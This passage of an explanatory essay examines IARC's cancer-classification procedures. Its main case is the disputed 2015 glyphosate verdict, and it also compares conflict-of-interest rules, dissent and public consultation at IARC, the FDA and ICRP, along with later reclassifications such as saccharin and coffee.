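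GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, examined 17 meetings of committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA had invited an average of about 29 members to each. It excluded members 15 times (about 3 per cent of invitations), granted one financial waiver, and seven times allowed members to take part despite doubts about whether they would appear impartial. The rules therefore excluded few of the members invited, but by then many experts with obvious conflicts may have stopped accepting invitations, or the FDA may have stopped inviting them.

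The FDA's system depends heavily on officials' discretion, and the public has little way to judge how they use it. GAO found that the agency had still not finalised guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts more than 13 years after a law required that guidance. IARC also uses discretion, but the results are easier to follow because anyone can see whether it has made a person a Working Group member or an Invited Specialist.

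Other critics complain that the rules overlook academics' own interests in the outcome. A scientist who made her name by showing that a chemical causes cancer has reasons to want IARC to agree, since a Group 1 classification could bring her citations, grants and invitations, and a reassuring verdict might suggest that she had wasted years of work. Critics made such accusations against individuals in the glyphosate review.

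The FDA evidence also gives this complaint some support. The study found little sign that members voted in line with their financial interests. Their level of expertise and links to advocacy groups did more to explain their votes, in both directions. The New York Times noted that professional and ideological conflicts can influence behaviour too, but that researchers have studied them less than financial ones.

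Panel members can also have indirect financial ties through organisations they support. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that receive money from drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of the committees' scientific members.

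IARC asks about public statements and other non-financial interests. It defends letting researchers judge their own field mainly by citing its experience. The Preamble says that over several decades, the overwhelming majority of members have been committed to evaluating the evidence objectively, and not to promoting their own results. That may well be true, but IARC is assessing people it selected, and drug companies would probably say much the same about their advisers.

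A better argument for treating career interests less strictly than money is that anyone can read a member's papers and see what she has concluded, whereas a consulting contract may be secret. A panel can also balance researchers who have reached different conclusions, as IARC tries to do by seeking diverse views. That doesn't work for financial interests if everyone who would pay for advice about a chemical wants the same verdict.

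IARC could easily tighten its rule about members' own studies. It already prevents members from leading the discussion of their own work. It could also ask them to answer questions about a study and then leave while the others decide how much weight to give it. This would work well for an agent with dozens of studies by many authors, but if an agent has only three important studies of people, it might exclude the members who best understand how the researchers estimated exposure.

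## The glyphosate classification and the dispute over it

Glyphosate is the most heavily used weedkiller in the world. Monsanto introduced it as Roundup in 1974, and farmers used far more of it once seed companies offered crops that survive spraying. In March 2015, an IARC Working Group classified glyphosate in Group 2A, probably carcinogenic to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) all disagreed. The dispute soon spread from the evidence to the people and procedures behind the classification.

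### How the Working Group reached Group 2A

Seventeen experts from 11 countries met in Lyon from 3 to 10 March to evaluate glyphosate and four other pesticides, according to IARC (2015). They worked under the 2006 version of the Preamble.

The human evidence mainly concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of cancers of the lymphatic system. Most of it came from case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with a disease, and similar people without it, about their past exposures. These studies depend on memory, and people with lymphoma may try harder than healthy people to recall the chemicals they have handled. The Agricultural Health Study avoided this problem by asking more than 50,000 pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina about their pesticide use before recording who developed cancer.

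The table shows the six studies of non-Hodgkin lymphoma that IARC combined in its monograph on glyphosate. A ratio above 1 means lymphoma was more common among people who had used glyphosate, and the brackets give the 95 per cent confidence interval. If the interval includes 1, chance cannot be ruled out by the usual standard.

| Study | Cases who had used glyphosate | Ratio before adjusting for other pesticides | Ratio after adjusting |
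|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern United States | 36 | Not given | 2.1 (1.1–4.0) |
| Canada | 51 | 1.2 (0.83–1.74) | Not done |
| Sweden, 1987–1992 | 8 | 3.04 (1.08–8.52) | 1.85 (0.55–6.20) |
| Sweden, 1999–2002 | 29 | 2.02 (1.10–3.71) | 1.51 (0.77–2.94) |
| France | 12 | 1.0 (0.5–2.2) | Not done |
| Agricultural Health Study | At least 61 | Not given | 1.1 (0.7–1.9) |

Farmers who spray glyphosate usually spray other chemicals too, so the last column matters most. Both Swedish ratios fell and lost statistical significance after adjustment. The American ratio stayed significant, but a more conservative method reduced it to 1.6 (0.9–2.8). In Canada, people who used glyphosate on more than two days a year had a ratio of 2.12, but the researchers did not adjust for other pesticides. In the Agricultural Health Study, the heaviest users had no more lymphoma than the lightest.

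An earlier analysis had combined these studies into a ratio of 1.5. The Working Group repeated the calculation with the adjusted Swedish figures and got 1.3, with a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.65, which barely excludes 1. Combining studies also does not remove a bias they share. The group graded the human evidence as limited, which seems right for a credible association that confounding or faulty memory might explain.

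The animal evidence determined the classification. In one study, male mice whose food was 3 per cent glyphosate developed kidney tumours so rare in that strain that a historical database recorded only one case among 725 males. In another, male mice at the highest dose developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels. The Working Group found that tumours in males rose significantly with dose in both studies, which met IARC's standard for sufficient evidence. Neither study found a significant increase in females. Male rats in two other studies had more benign pancreatic tumours, but these neither rose steadily with dose nor appeared to become malignant.

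The group judged two of the studies that counted against glyphosate to be inadequate. In one, a weedkiller containing glyphosate promoted skin growths in mice, but nobody had examined the growths under a microscope. The other reported more mammary tumours in female rats but had only ten animals of each sex per group.

The IARC panel found strong evidence that glyphosate damages DNA and causes oxidative stress. Most of this evidence came from laboratory animals and human cells, while tests in bacteria were negative. In one study of communities exposed to aerial spraying, a marker of chromosome damage in residents' blood rose after the spraying in three of four areas. Kathryn Guyton, an IARC toxicologist, explained in Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* that this mechanistic evidence supported the classification but did not determine it, because the other two grades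 were enough for Group 2A.

The classification is also fairly robust. Under the decision table that IARC adopted in 2019, glyphosate would stay in Group 2A even if any one of the three grades were a step lower. To move it to Group 2B, a critic would have to show that the Working Group got at least two of them wrong.

### Why the regulators disagreed

EFSA concluded in November 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. ECHA decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen. EPA concluded that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" and reaffirmed this as recently as 2020, according to the National Law Review. The Australian regulator, APVMA, reviewed IARC's monograph and saw no grounds to reconsider glyphosate's approval. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, publishes a collection of such assessments.

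One common explanation is that regulators read company studies that IARC could not use. Shortly before the Lyon meeting, Helmut Greim and colleagues, one of whom worked for Monsanto, published a review article summarising 14 long-term studies in mice and rats. The Working Group set aside seven of them because neither the article nor its online tables gave enough detail about, for example, survival and how tissues were examined.

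Of the seven studies, none of the four in rats reported a significant increase in tumours, but two of the three in mice did. The table compares the tumours in male mice from those two studies with the tumours IARC relied on.

| Mice and tumour | No glyphosate | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose | Counted by IARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1, kidney | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 | Yes |
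| CD-1, blood vessels | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | Yes |
| Swiss, lymphoma | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | No |
| CD-1, lymphoma | 0 of 51 | 1 of 51 | 2 of 51 | 5 of 51 | No |
| CD-1, lung carcinoma | 5 of 51 | 5 of 51 | 7 of 51 | 11 of 51 | No |

If the Working Group had accepted these studies, the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer might have been stronger in mice and weaker in rats. Regulators had reasons to discount the extra mouse tumours. For example, they suspected that the Swiss mice had a viral infection, and a fifth of the untreated males had lymphoma. But these reasons concern how to interpret the data rather than who had access to it.

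Access to studies probably mattered more for the evidence on DNA damage. In 2019 Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has worked as an expert for people suing Monsanto, compared the studies behind the two verdicts. He found that EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99 per cent of them negative, while IARC relied mostly on journal articles, 70 per cent of them positive. The companies' interests may explain part of that gap, but journals are also more likely to publish positive results.

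The choice of statistical test explains part of the disagreement about the mouse studies. A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the undosed animals, while a trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all the groups.

The blood-vessel tumours show how much this can matter. Four of the 50 mice at the highest dose had one, and none of the 50 undosed mice did. If glyphosate had no effect, the chance that all four tumours would fall in the dosed group is about 1 in 17, which just misses the usual cut-off of 1 in 20. Another 100 mice received lower doses and had no such tumours either. Including them, the chance that all four would fall in the highest-dose group is only about 1 in 280. For the kidney tumours, the Working Group's trend test gave a probability of about 1 in 30, while comparing the highest-dose group with the undosed mice gives about 1 in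 3.

The trend test uses more of the data, so IARC had good reason to rely on it. But pathologists examine dozens of tissues in both sexes, and 40 independent tests with a cut-off of 1 in 20 should produce about two positive results by chance. Regulators made this point and added that the tumours mostly appeared at very high doses and did not recur consistently in other studies.

IARC replied that the tumours were rare types and appeared in mice without signs of toxicity. That reply is weaker for the kidney tumours because, according to the monograph, mice at the highest dose in that study weighed consistently less than the others. The choice of test does not fully explain the disagreement either. After IARC's verdict, the German agency that prepared the European assessment also ran trend tests and confirmed that several were significant, but it still attributed the tumours to chance.

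Another possible explanation is that IARC considered commercial weedkillers, while regulators mainly assessed pure glyphosate. Roundup also contains surfactants, which help it stick to leaves and enter them, and some of these are more toxic than glyphosate. Farmers are exposed to the whole mixture, so the human studies cannot separate the effects of its ingredients. This difference in what was assessed may explain some of the disagreement about DNA damage, although IARC found strong evidence for pure glyphosate as well. It cannot explain the disagreement about tumours in animals, because IARC based its grade on studies of pure glyphosate.

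IARC and ECHA reached different conclusions about glyphosate even though both classify hazard. ECHA's rules include a category for suspected carcinogens that requires only limited evidence, and ECHA did not put glyphosate in it. The common explanation for the dispute, that IARC assessed hazard while the regulators assessed risk, therefore doesn't account for ECHA's decision. It does account for the 2016 conclusion of a joint committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. That conclusion is compatible with IARC's because people eat very little glyphosate.

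Much of the disagreement was a matter of judgement. Regulators gave great weight to the Agricultural Health Study, while IARC considered its follow-up too short to outweigh the other studies. Regulators also treated inconsistent animal results as a sign of chance, whereas IARC's criteria allow two positive studies to count as sufficient evidence even when others are negative. David Eastmond, a toxicologist who served on the 2016 committee, called the overall picture "messy" in FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut*, and thought people were interpreting that messiness differently.

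### The unpublished farm study

The most serious complaint about IARC's procedure was that the Working Group did not use data its chair knew about. The chair, Aaron Blair, was a retired epidemiologist from the US National Cancer Institute and one of the researchers on the Agricultural Health Study. In June 2017 Reuters reported that he had known before the meeting about newer, unpublished results showing no link between glyphosate and lymphoma. He had acknowledged in sworn testimony that these results would have made a Group 2A classification less likely.

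IARC replied that the results fell under its rule against unpublished studies, which was already in its 2006 Preamble. Without that rule, Blair could have asked his colleagues to rely on figures that he had helped produce and that no journal had reviewed. Those figures favoured glyphosate, but another chair might use unpublished figures against a different chemical.

The results appeared in November 2017. Among 54,251 applicators, those who had used glyphosate most had a ratio of 0.87 for non-Hodgkin lymphoma compared with those who had never used it, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.20. The longer follow-up also weakened IARC's main reason for discounting the study. One remaining objection is that more than a third of the participants did not complete a later questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later glyphosate use.

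The new data did not settle the question. *Exposure to glyphosate-based herbicides and risk for non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Zhang, Rana and colleagues, 2019) combined them with the case-control studies and found a risk ratio of 1.41 among the most heavily exposed people. It focused on that group because a real effect should be easiest to detect there, but critics argued that this choice inflated the result. Even if the Working Group had seen the new data and graded the human evidence as inadequate, its other two grades could still have supported Group 2A.

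The case is therefore poor evidence that Blair or IARC hid anything decisive, but it does show a drawback of the publication rule. The chair knew that the largest study on the subject had important new results, and the group had to reach a verdict without considering them. IARC could have postponed its review of glyphosate or set a date to reconsider the verdict once the results were published, but it did neither.

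### Christopher Portier and the law firms

Christopher Portier, a statistician who had led a US environmental health agency, chaired the 2014 advisory group that recommended glyphosate for review. He attended the Lyon meeting as an Invited Specialist because he was working part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Shortly after IARC announced its verdict that month, he agreed to advise a law firm on claims against Monsanto, and he later testified that he had received about $160,000 for such work. He also organised a letter from more than 90 scientists urging European officials to disregard EFSA's conclusion.

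IARC pointed out that Invited Specialists take no part in the evaluation. Portier said his work on the glyphosate litigation began after the meeting, and he denied that money had influenced his opinion.

IARC identified his link to the campaign group and limited his role because of it, so its conflict-of-interest rule worked as intended. He could still join discussions throughout the meeting, and nobody outside the room can measure how much he influenced the members. But the payments are not evidence that he changed a grade, and 17 other people were responsible for the verdict.

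The clearer fault is that the 2006 Preamble's section on participants did not restrict the paid work they could accept after the meeting. IARC now prohibits such work until the volume is published, but this rule would cover a case like Portier's only if it also applied to Invited Specialists. Even then, it would have delayed his contract by only about four months, because IARC published the glyphosate monograph at the end of July. A ban of several years would do more to reassure the public, but it might discourage experts from attending.

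### The changes between drafts

In October 2017 Reuters compared a draft of the monograph's chapter on animal studies with the published version. It found ten changes, according to an account reproduced by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that often defends agricultural biotechnology. Each change removed a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate causes tumors or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters could not find out who had made the changes.

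IARC answered that the draft was a working document and that the changes came from the Working Group's discussions. It said that the changes mostly concerned the review article by Greim and colleagues. The members had removed the article's conclusions about company studies because they decided they could not check them. This account fits the monograph, which describes each of the seven studies and gives the reason the group could not evaluate it.

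A single decision to stop repeating the companies' conclusions could have produced most of the ten changes, although it looks suspicious that they all went in the same direction. The epidemiologist Tom Sorahan, who attended the meeting as Monsanto's observer, reported to the company that, in his opinion, the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines. His account is useful because Monsanto had a strong reason to want evidence of misconduct.

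Readers still cannot trace each change to an argument, because IARC does not release its drafts. IARC had no public record with which to answer the accusation of manipulation, though the episode does not show that anyone manipulated the text.

### Monsanto's influence on the literature

The lawsuits against Monsanto also made many of its internal documents public. Some concerned a review from 2000 by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In a 2015 email, the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested that company staff could write parts of a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign. He recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way.

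The journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted the review in December 2025. Its editor cited the apparent ghostwriting and objected that the review's conclusions about cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies. Bayer responded that Monsanto's contribution "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the paper's acknowledgments had disclosed it, according to FactCheck.org.

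After IARC's classification, Monsanto also paid for a project that produced *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (2016). The paper's full title refers to "four independent expert panels", which examined the evidence in light of IARC's assessment. Internal Monsanto emails later showed that Heydens had commented on and edited drafts. In 2018 the journal issued an expression of concern because the authors had not fully disclosed the company's involvement.

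Another document from the lawsuits is a confidential draft of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of glyphosate exposure and risk of lymphohematopoietic cancers*, by Ellen Chang and Elizabeth Delzell. Its file name indicates that it carries Heydens's comments. The published version acknowledged Monsanto's funding and reported a combined ratio of 1.3 for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the same as the Working Group's. But Chang and Delzell concluded that the evidence did not establish a causal link. IARC had not claimed that it did, since it graded the human evidence as limited. The company's involvement therefore raises more concern about how reviews framed the evidence than about this calculation.

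These documents are good evidence that Monsanto tried to shape the scientific literature while concealing some of its role, but they do not show that glyphosate causes cancer. Regulators mainly assess the underlying experiments, and retracting a review does not change those experiments' results. Still, manufacturers paid for many of the experiments, so regulators depend on companies for data even when they ignore the companies' reviews.

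The affair also shows that IARC's publication rule lets outsiders read a paper but does not reveal who wrote it. The Working Group protected itself in 2015 by looking for the data behind the Greim article's conclusions and setting the studies aside when it could not find enough. This check works better for experiments, which have data to examine, than for reviews that mostly offer opinions.

### New evidence in 2025 and 2026

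In 2025 researchers at Italy's Ramazzini Institute and their colleagues published a two-year study of more than 1,000 rats. They gave the animals glyphosate or commercial weedkillers in drinking water from before birth, according to EHN's *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers*. The lowest dose was 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which the European Union considers acceptable for people. In every exposed group, the researchers reported more tumours of several rare types, including leukaemia. EHN's *Common pesticide causes multiple malignant tumors in rats* adds that some tumours appeared early in life and that the weedkillers were Roundup Bioflow and RangerPro.

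The study addresses two weaknesses in the earlier evidence. It began exposure before birth, when animals may be more vulnerable, and it tested commercial products alongside pure glyphosate. It also undermines the regulators' argument that tumours appear only at extreme doses. But it examined many types of tumour in many groups, so chance findings are at least as likely as in the older studies. Another laboratory would need to reproduce the leukaemia result before it could be strong evidence on its own.

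The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) then reviewed the whole subject, following a request in late 2025 from the Department of Health and Human Services. The department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long said that glyphosate causes cancer and was one of the lawyers who worked on the Roundup cases. Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues (2026) prepared the protocol for reviewing animal studies, and Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues (2026) prepared the protocol for human studies. Outside experts reviewed both protocols, which share the title *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol*.

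NIEHS originally planned to grade the overall strength of the evidence, much as IARC does. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that the team later decided to write journal articles instead, without those formal conclusions. This makes the results harder to compare with IARC's. It also weakens the protocol's safeguard against researchers changing their methods after seeing the data, although NIEHS disclosed the change.

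NIEHS released three papers in November 2026, before peer review. The review of human studies found a positive association between glyphosate-based weedkillers and cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. According to Il Fatto Alimentare, an Italian food news site, the review covered 11 publications from eight studies. It gave non-Hodgkin lymphoma a rating of "some evidence" and rated the evidence for multiple myeloma and Hodgkin lymphoma as inconclusive, the site reports. The review seems to have kept such ratings from the original plan, at least for individual cancers.

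An earlier analysis combined eight studies and found that people exposed to glyphosate had a 3 per cent higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. NIEHS found that leaving out a large Mayo Clinic study, which showed no effect, raised the figure to 41 per cent, although chance could still explain the increased risk. The average therefore depends heavily on one study, but that is not a reason to prefer the higher figure, since leaving out the study with the highest risk estimate would presumably lower the average.

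The animal review covered six studies in mice and nine in rats, and linked glyphosate to tumours in both species. The third paper combined the evidence and concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen". According to Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, it also said the effects were generally small and studies did not consistently reproduce them. This assessment is close to what IARC's grades implied in 2015.

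The Center for Biological Diversity, in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), contrasted the findings with EPA's position and complained that nobody outside EPA peer-reviews the agency's own cancer findings. Health Nerd, in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026), objected that the papers contain no new data and provide little support for a link.

In the blog post *The NIH Glyphosate Report*, the pseudonymous writer Cremieux tried to separate any effect of glyphosate from the effects of other pesticides. Three studies of farmers that adjusted for other chemicals gave a combined ratio of 1.04, while two that did not gave 1.90. Nobody appears to have checked these calculations independently, but the pattern resembles the fall in the Swedish ratios after adjustment. According to The Defender's *NIH Researchers Link Glyphosate to Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma, Leukemia*,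 the NIEHS researchers thought bias was unlikely to explain the associations but could not rule it out.

The papers give some support to IARC's view that there is a hazard worth taking seriously. They do not show that the Working Group should have chosen Group 1, and they rely on many of the human studies disputed since 2015.

### The courts and EPA's reassessment

IARC's classification prompted thousands of lawsuits from people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma who had used Roundup. Many argued that Monsanto should have warned them about a risk of cancer. In one case, a Missouri jury awarded John Durnell $1.25 million, and Monsanto appealed to the US Supreme Court.

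On 25 June 2026 the Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Federal law forbids states to impose pesticide labeling requirements that add to or differ from EPA's. The majority held that a jury award for a missing cancer warning would count as such a requirement, at least where EPA has evaluated the risk. The National Law Review notes that states can still ban a pesticide, and that the Court did not decide whether federal law blocks claims about anything other than the label.

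The Court ruled that EPA's judgement determines the label in the United States, but did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. California, which had listed glyphosate as a direct result of IARC's verdict, had already met a similar limit in 2023, when a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not force companies to print its cancer warning for glyphosate because the warning was too controversial for the government to compel.

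Bayer still faced legal costs after the ruling. On 20 November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a settlement worth up to 7.25 billion dollars, according to Entrevue's *Une étude américaine interroge à nouveau le lien entre glyphosate et lymphomes*. Il Fatto Alimentare reports that individual payments range from 10,000 to 165,000 dollars and that the settlement also covers people who develop lymphoma over the next 21 years. Bayer does not admit liability. A company may settle because trials are expensive and unpredictable, so the size of the payment is weak evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer.

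In 2022 a federal court overturned the human health part of EPA's assessment and told the agency to reconsider. EPA now expects to finish its review early in 2027, according to GeekWeek's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi*. An EPA spokesperson told The Defender that the agency would screen the NIEHS papers against the same criteria as other published research.

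EPA also faces political pressure from both directions. In February 2026 President Trump issued an order promoting glyphosate production as necessary for national security, while Kennedy, whose department is helping EPA with the science, continued to describe glyphosate as dangerous. The Supreme Court's ruling has made EPA's answer matter more. If the agency reverses its position and requires a cancer warning, the federal law that now protects Bayer's label would force the company to change the label.

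## Consensus, dissent and the revision of verdicts

The 17 experts who evaluated glyphosate issued a single verdict, as every IARC Working Group does. ICRP also publishes its recommendations in the name of the whole body. Neither requires unanimity, so both need a way to settle disagreements. They also need a way to replace a verdict when the evidence no longer supports it.

### What IARC means by consensus

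The IARC Preamble defines consensus as "broad agreement among the Working Group, but not necessarily unanimity", and does not specify what share of the members must agree. In a group of 17, agreement among 16 would clearly be enough, but a nine-to-eight split would be hard to call broad agreement. The group and its chair have to judge the cases in between.

If it isn't clear whether the members agree, the chair may poll them to find out how far their opinions differ. The Preamble has no rule for turning the result into a decision.

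When members interpret the evidence in substantially different ways, the classification follows the consensus view. The published volume may also summarise the other interpretations, give the scientific reasons for them and indicate how much support each had. A classification such as "Group 2B" does not itself show whether every member supported it or several objected.

### The dissent over mobile phones

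In May 2011, an IARC Working Group classified radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, which carry mobile phone signals, as possibly carcinogenic to humans (Group 2B). IARC's *Non-ionizing radiation, part 2* (2013) records that most members graded the human evidence as limited, while a minority thought it was inadequate.

The disagreement was mainly about two case-control studies of glioma, a type of brain tumour. The larger one, INTERPHONE, compared 2,708 people with glioma and 2,972 people without it, in several countries. Regular phone users had an odds ratio of 0.81, which would suggest that phones protect against glioma. The Working Group thought this probably reflected selection bias, at least in part, because only 53 per cent of the people invited as controls took part. The ratio rose above 1 only in the tenth of users with the most call time, at least 1,640 hours, for whom it was 1.40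 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.89).

The other study, from Sweden, compared 1,148 people with glioma with 2,438 controls and found a more regular pattern, with the odds ratio rising from 1.2 for people with up to 1,000 hours of calls to 1.5 for those with up to 2,000 hours and 2.5 for those with more.

The majority accepted that bias could have affected both studies, but did not think it could explain everything they found. The minority gave four reasons for disagreeing:

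- The two studies were inconsistent with each other.
- In INTERPHONE, the risk did not rise steadily with phone use.
- A study of mobile-phone subscribers across Denmark had found no increase in either glioma or acoustic neuroma, a tumour of the nerve that leads from the ear to the brain.
- Glioma had not become more common in the population as phones spread.

The last two reasons are weaker than they look. The Danish researchers knew only who had a phone subscription, so they could not separate heavy users from people who hardly called anyone. Most of the trend studies covered only the years before the early 2000s, which was too soon to detect a cancer that takes decades to develop. These weaknesses explain why the studies might have missed an effect, but they are not evidence that there is one.

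Evidence from two large studies that partly conflict can reasonably fit IARC's definition of either "limited" or "inadequate", so panel members could disagree without anyone misreading the rules.

The grade for the human evidence decided the classification, because the group had also graded the animal evidence as limited and found only weak evidence of a mechanism. If it had called the human evidence inadequate, radiofrequency fields would normally have gone into Group 3, and IARC would not have attached the word "carcinogenic" to a technology that had 4.6 billion subscribers in 2009.

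The volume sets out the minority's arguments clearly but does not name or count the dissenters. A medical journal summary quoted by ecancer referred to "a few members". According to Microwave News, a specialist newsletter, the US National Cancer Institute confirmed that its scientist Peter Inskip had missed the final vote and would join a small group in a minority opinion. Microwave News later reported that Inskip had walked out before the vote, that one or two others had also disagreed, and that the decision was otherwise close to unanimous.

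If that is right, the word "minority" makes the split sound larger than it was. IARC could have removed the doubt by publishing how many members were on each side. It could have done so without naming them, since naming them might make members less willing to object.

### How ICRP adopts a text

An earlier version of ICRP's constitution required the Main Commission to decide by majority vote, and members could vote at a meeting or by post. Proposals had to reach the chairman at least 56 days before a meeting so that he could circulate them to members and other qualified people.

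An ICRP member who disagreed could submit a written minority opinion, which ICRP could append to the minutes of the meeting. This gave dissenters a clearer right to a record than IARC's members have, but fewer people would see it in the minutes. Someone who read only the ICRP report would not learn that, for example, three members had wanted a stricter limit. Such information would be particularly useful for a dose limit, which depends partly on value judgments.

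### Closed drafts and public consultation

IARC doesn't release a Working Group's drafts before or after the meeting. It explains that the drafts "would give an incomplete and possibly misleading impression" of the consensus the group develops over a week of discussion.

IARC panel members may change their minds several times in a week, and a leaked draft could lead a newspaper to report a classification that the panel later rejected. This is a good reason to keep drafts private until the verdict, but a weaker reason to keep them private afterwards, when a published record could help IARC answer accusations like those over glyphosate.

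The public can contribute at several stages before the meeting, but nobody outside it can comment on a draft verdict.

ICRP, by contrast, consults the public on its drafts. It first did so in the late 1980s, on the draft of its 1990 recommendations. Consultations became regular from about 1999, once the internet made them practical, and ICRP now requires one for every report in its journal. It usually makes an exception for documents that consist mainly of calculated values, such as tables for converting one measure of radiation into another.

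#### The argument over outside peer review

A critic could complain that no outsider peer-reviews the Monographs, as the Center for Biological Diversity did about EPA's cancer findings. The experts who write and approve a volume may miss a gap in an argument they have spent months developing, and toxicologists in the group have to rely on its epidemiologists for much of the human evidence. Outside reviewers of the glyphosate volume could have raised the regulators' point about chance findings before the verdict was final.

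IARC replies that a Monograph is "an extensive and thorough peer review" of the evidence. Journals have usually reviewed the studies already, so experts check them at least twice. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because only the group's own members check its reasoning, and they will share responsibility for it.

The timing of publication adds to the problem. In November 2025, IARC announced that the weedkiller atrazine was probably carcinogenic and said the full volume would follow in late 2026 or early 2027. According to The New Lede's *EPA dismisses new cancer warning on atrazine, echoing Syngenta criticisms* (2025), EPA accused IARC of stirring up fear and pointed out that the full assessment was at least a year away. EPA said it would consider any new science once the volume was published. EPA's objection to the tone of the announcement is debatable, but outside scientists do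 need the volume to check how the group weighed each study.

An outside review would also have drawbacks. The companies that make a chemical have the most reason to send comments and the money to send many. The verdict would have to stay secret for longer or become public while it could still change. IARC could avoid most of these problems by asking a few experts without conflicts of interest to review the text, and printing their comments alongside the group's replies.

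#### What ICRP's consultations have changed

ICRP held two rounds of public consultation on the recommendations it approved in March 2007. Its chairman, Lars-Erik Holm, said that the value of the advice it received "cannot be over-estimated" (*ICRP Approves New Fundamental Recommendations on Radiological Protection*, IRPA's copy of ICRP's announcement). However, neither Holm's statement nor ICRP's general account of its consultations gives an example of a recommendation that changed because of a comment.

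The clearest visible change was to the timetable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Request for Approval of Staff Comments on the 2005 Recommendations* (2005) shows that its chairman, Nils Diaz, voted in December 2004 on staff comments on a draft that ICRP was then calling its 2005 recommendations. ICRP did not adopt a text in 2005. It issued another draft, and NRC's *Staff Comments on the Draft Recommendations* (2006) includes a commissioner's request that the staff urge states, industry, professional bodies and public interest groups to write to ICRP directly. ICRP eventually issued the text as its 2007 recommendations. Criticism of the first draft probably contributed to the delay, although the dates alone can't prove it.

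ICRP could make its consultations more convincing by publishing a list of the main comments on each draft, with its response to each. Without one, a commenter can't easily tell whether ICRP rejected an argument or overlooked it.

Consultation also suits ICRP's work better than IARC's. Workers and employers can tell ICRP which risks they would accept and what they would lose under a lower limit, and both matter when choosing a limit. Whether acrylonitrile causes lung cancer does not depend on preferences, so the most useful comments to IARC would be about errors and missing studies. In the current revision, ICRP asked for views before drafting any recommendations, and Cantone, Magnoni and Osimani welcomed this on behalf of Italy's radiation protection specialists.

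### What leads IARC to reconsider

An IARC classification does not expire, but IARC can re-evaluate an agent when there is new evidence from studies of people, animals or mechanisms. It can also re-evaluate a known carcinogen if new studies suggest that the agent causes cancer in another part of the body. The new Working Group considers all the evidence, old and new, and does not have to defer to the previous verdict.

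New evidence about an agent doesn't guarantee a new review, because IARC has recently held only about three evaluation meetings a year, each covering a few agents. A public call that closed in November 2023 produced 151 nominations, which an Advisory Group considered over four days in March 2024, according to IARC (2024).

The wait for a new evaluation can exceed 13 years, as it did for radiofrequency fields. An earlier Advisory Group gave them high priority for 2020 to 2024, after two independent studies of cancer in animals. A November 2024 report (IARC, 2024) still listed the 2011 classification as current, and no new Working Group had considered whether the dissenters were right.

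An agent's class can change because the evidence changes or because the criteria do.

### Saccharin and coffee

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, was in Group 2B because it caused bladder tumours in rats. IARC's *Saccharin* (1987) graded the human evidence as inadequate because studies of people who used sweeteners gave inconsistent results.

Researchers then worked out how the rats got their tumours. At high doses, sodium saccharin causes a solid containing calcium phosphate to form in the rats' urine. The solid damages the lining of the bladder, and the surviving cells multiply to repair it, which can eventually lead to tumours. According to an evaluation on IPCS INCHEM, a chemical safety database, the same doses did not make bladder cells multiply in mice, hamsters or guinea pigs. Monkeys and other primates showed no such effect either, though they received lower doses.

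In 1999 IARC moved saccharin to Group 3. According to OEHHA, IARC did so because it concluded that the mechanism by which saccharin causes cancer in rats does not apply to humans, whose urine differs from that of rats in critical ways.

Saccharin's classification changed because both the evidence and the criteria had changed. The rat tumour findings considered in 1987 still stood in 1999, but scientists could now explain how the tumours arose. IARC could lower the classification on that basis only because it had begun giving mechanisms a larger role in 1991. Under criteria limited to human and animal studies, the rat tumours would have kept saccharin in Group 2B.

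Coffee moved in the same direction for a simpler reason, which was better evidence from studies of people. IARC put it in Group 2B in 1991, on limited evidence that it caused bladder cancer. By 2016, larger studies had better separated the effects of coffee from those of smoking, which used to be more common among coffee drinkers. They showed no consistent link with bladder cancer, so a Working Group moved coffee to Group 3.

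### The three classes of atrazine

Atrazine is one of the world's most widely used weedkillers, although the European Union has banned it. IARC has put it in three different classes, as the table shows.

| Published | Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanism | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Inadequate | Limited | Hormonal effects supported a hazard | Group 2B |
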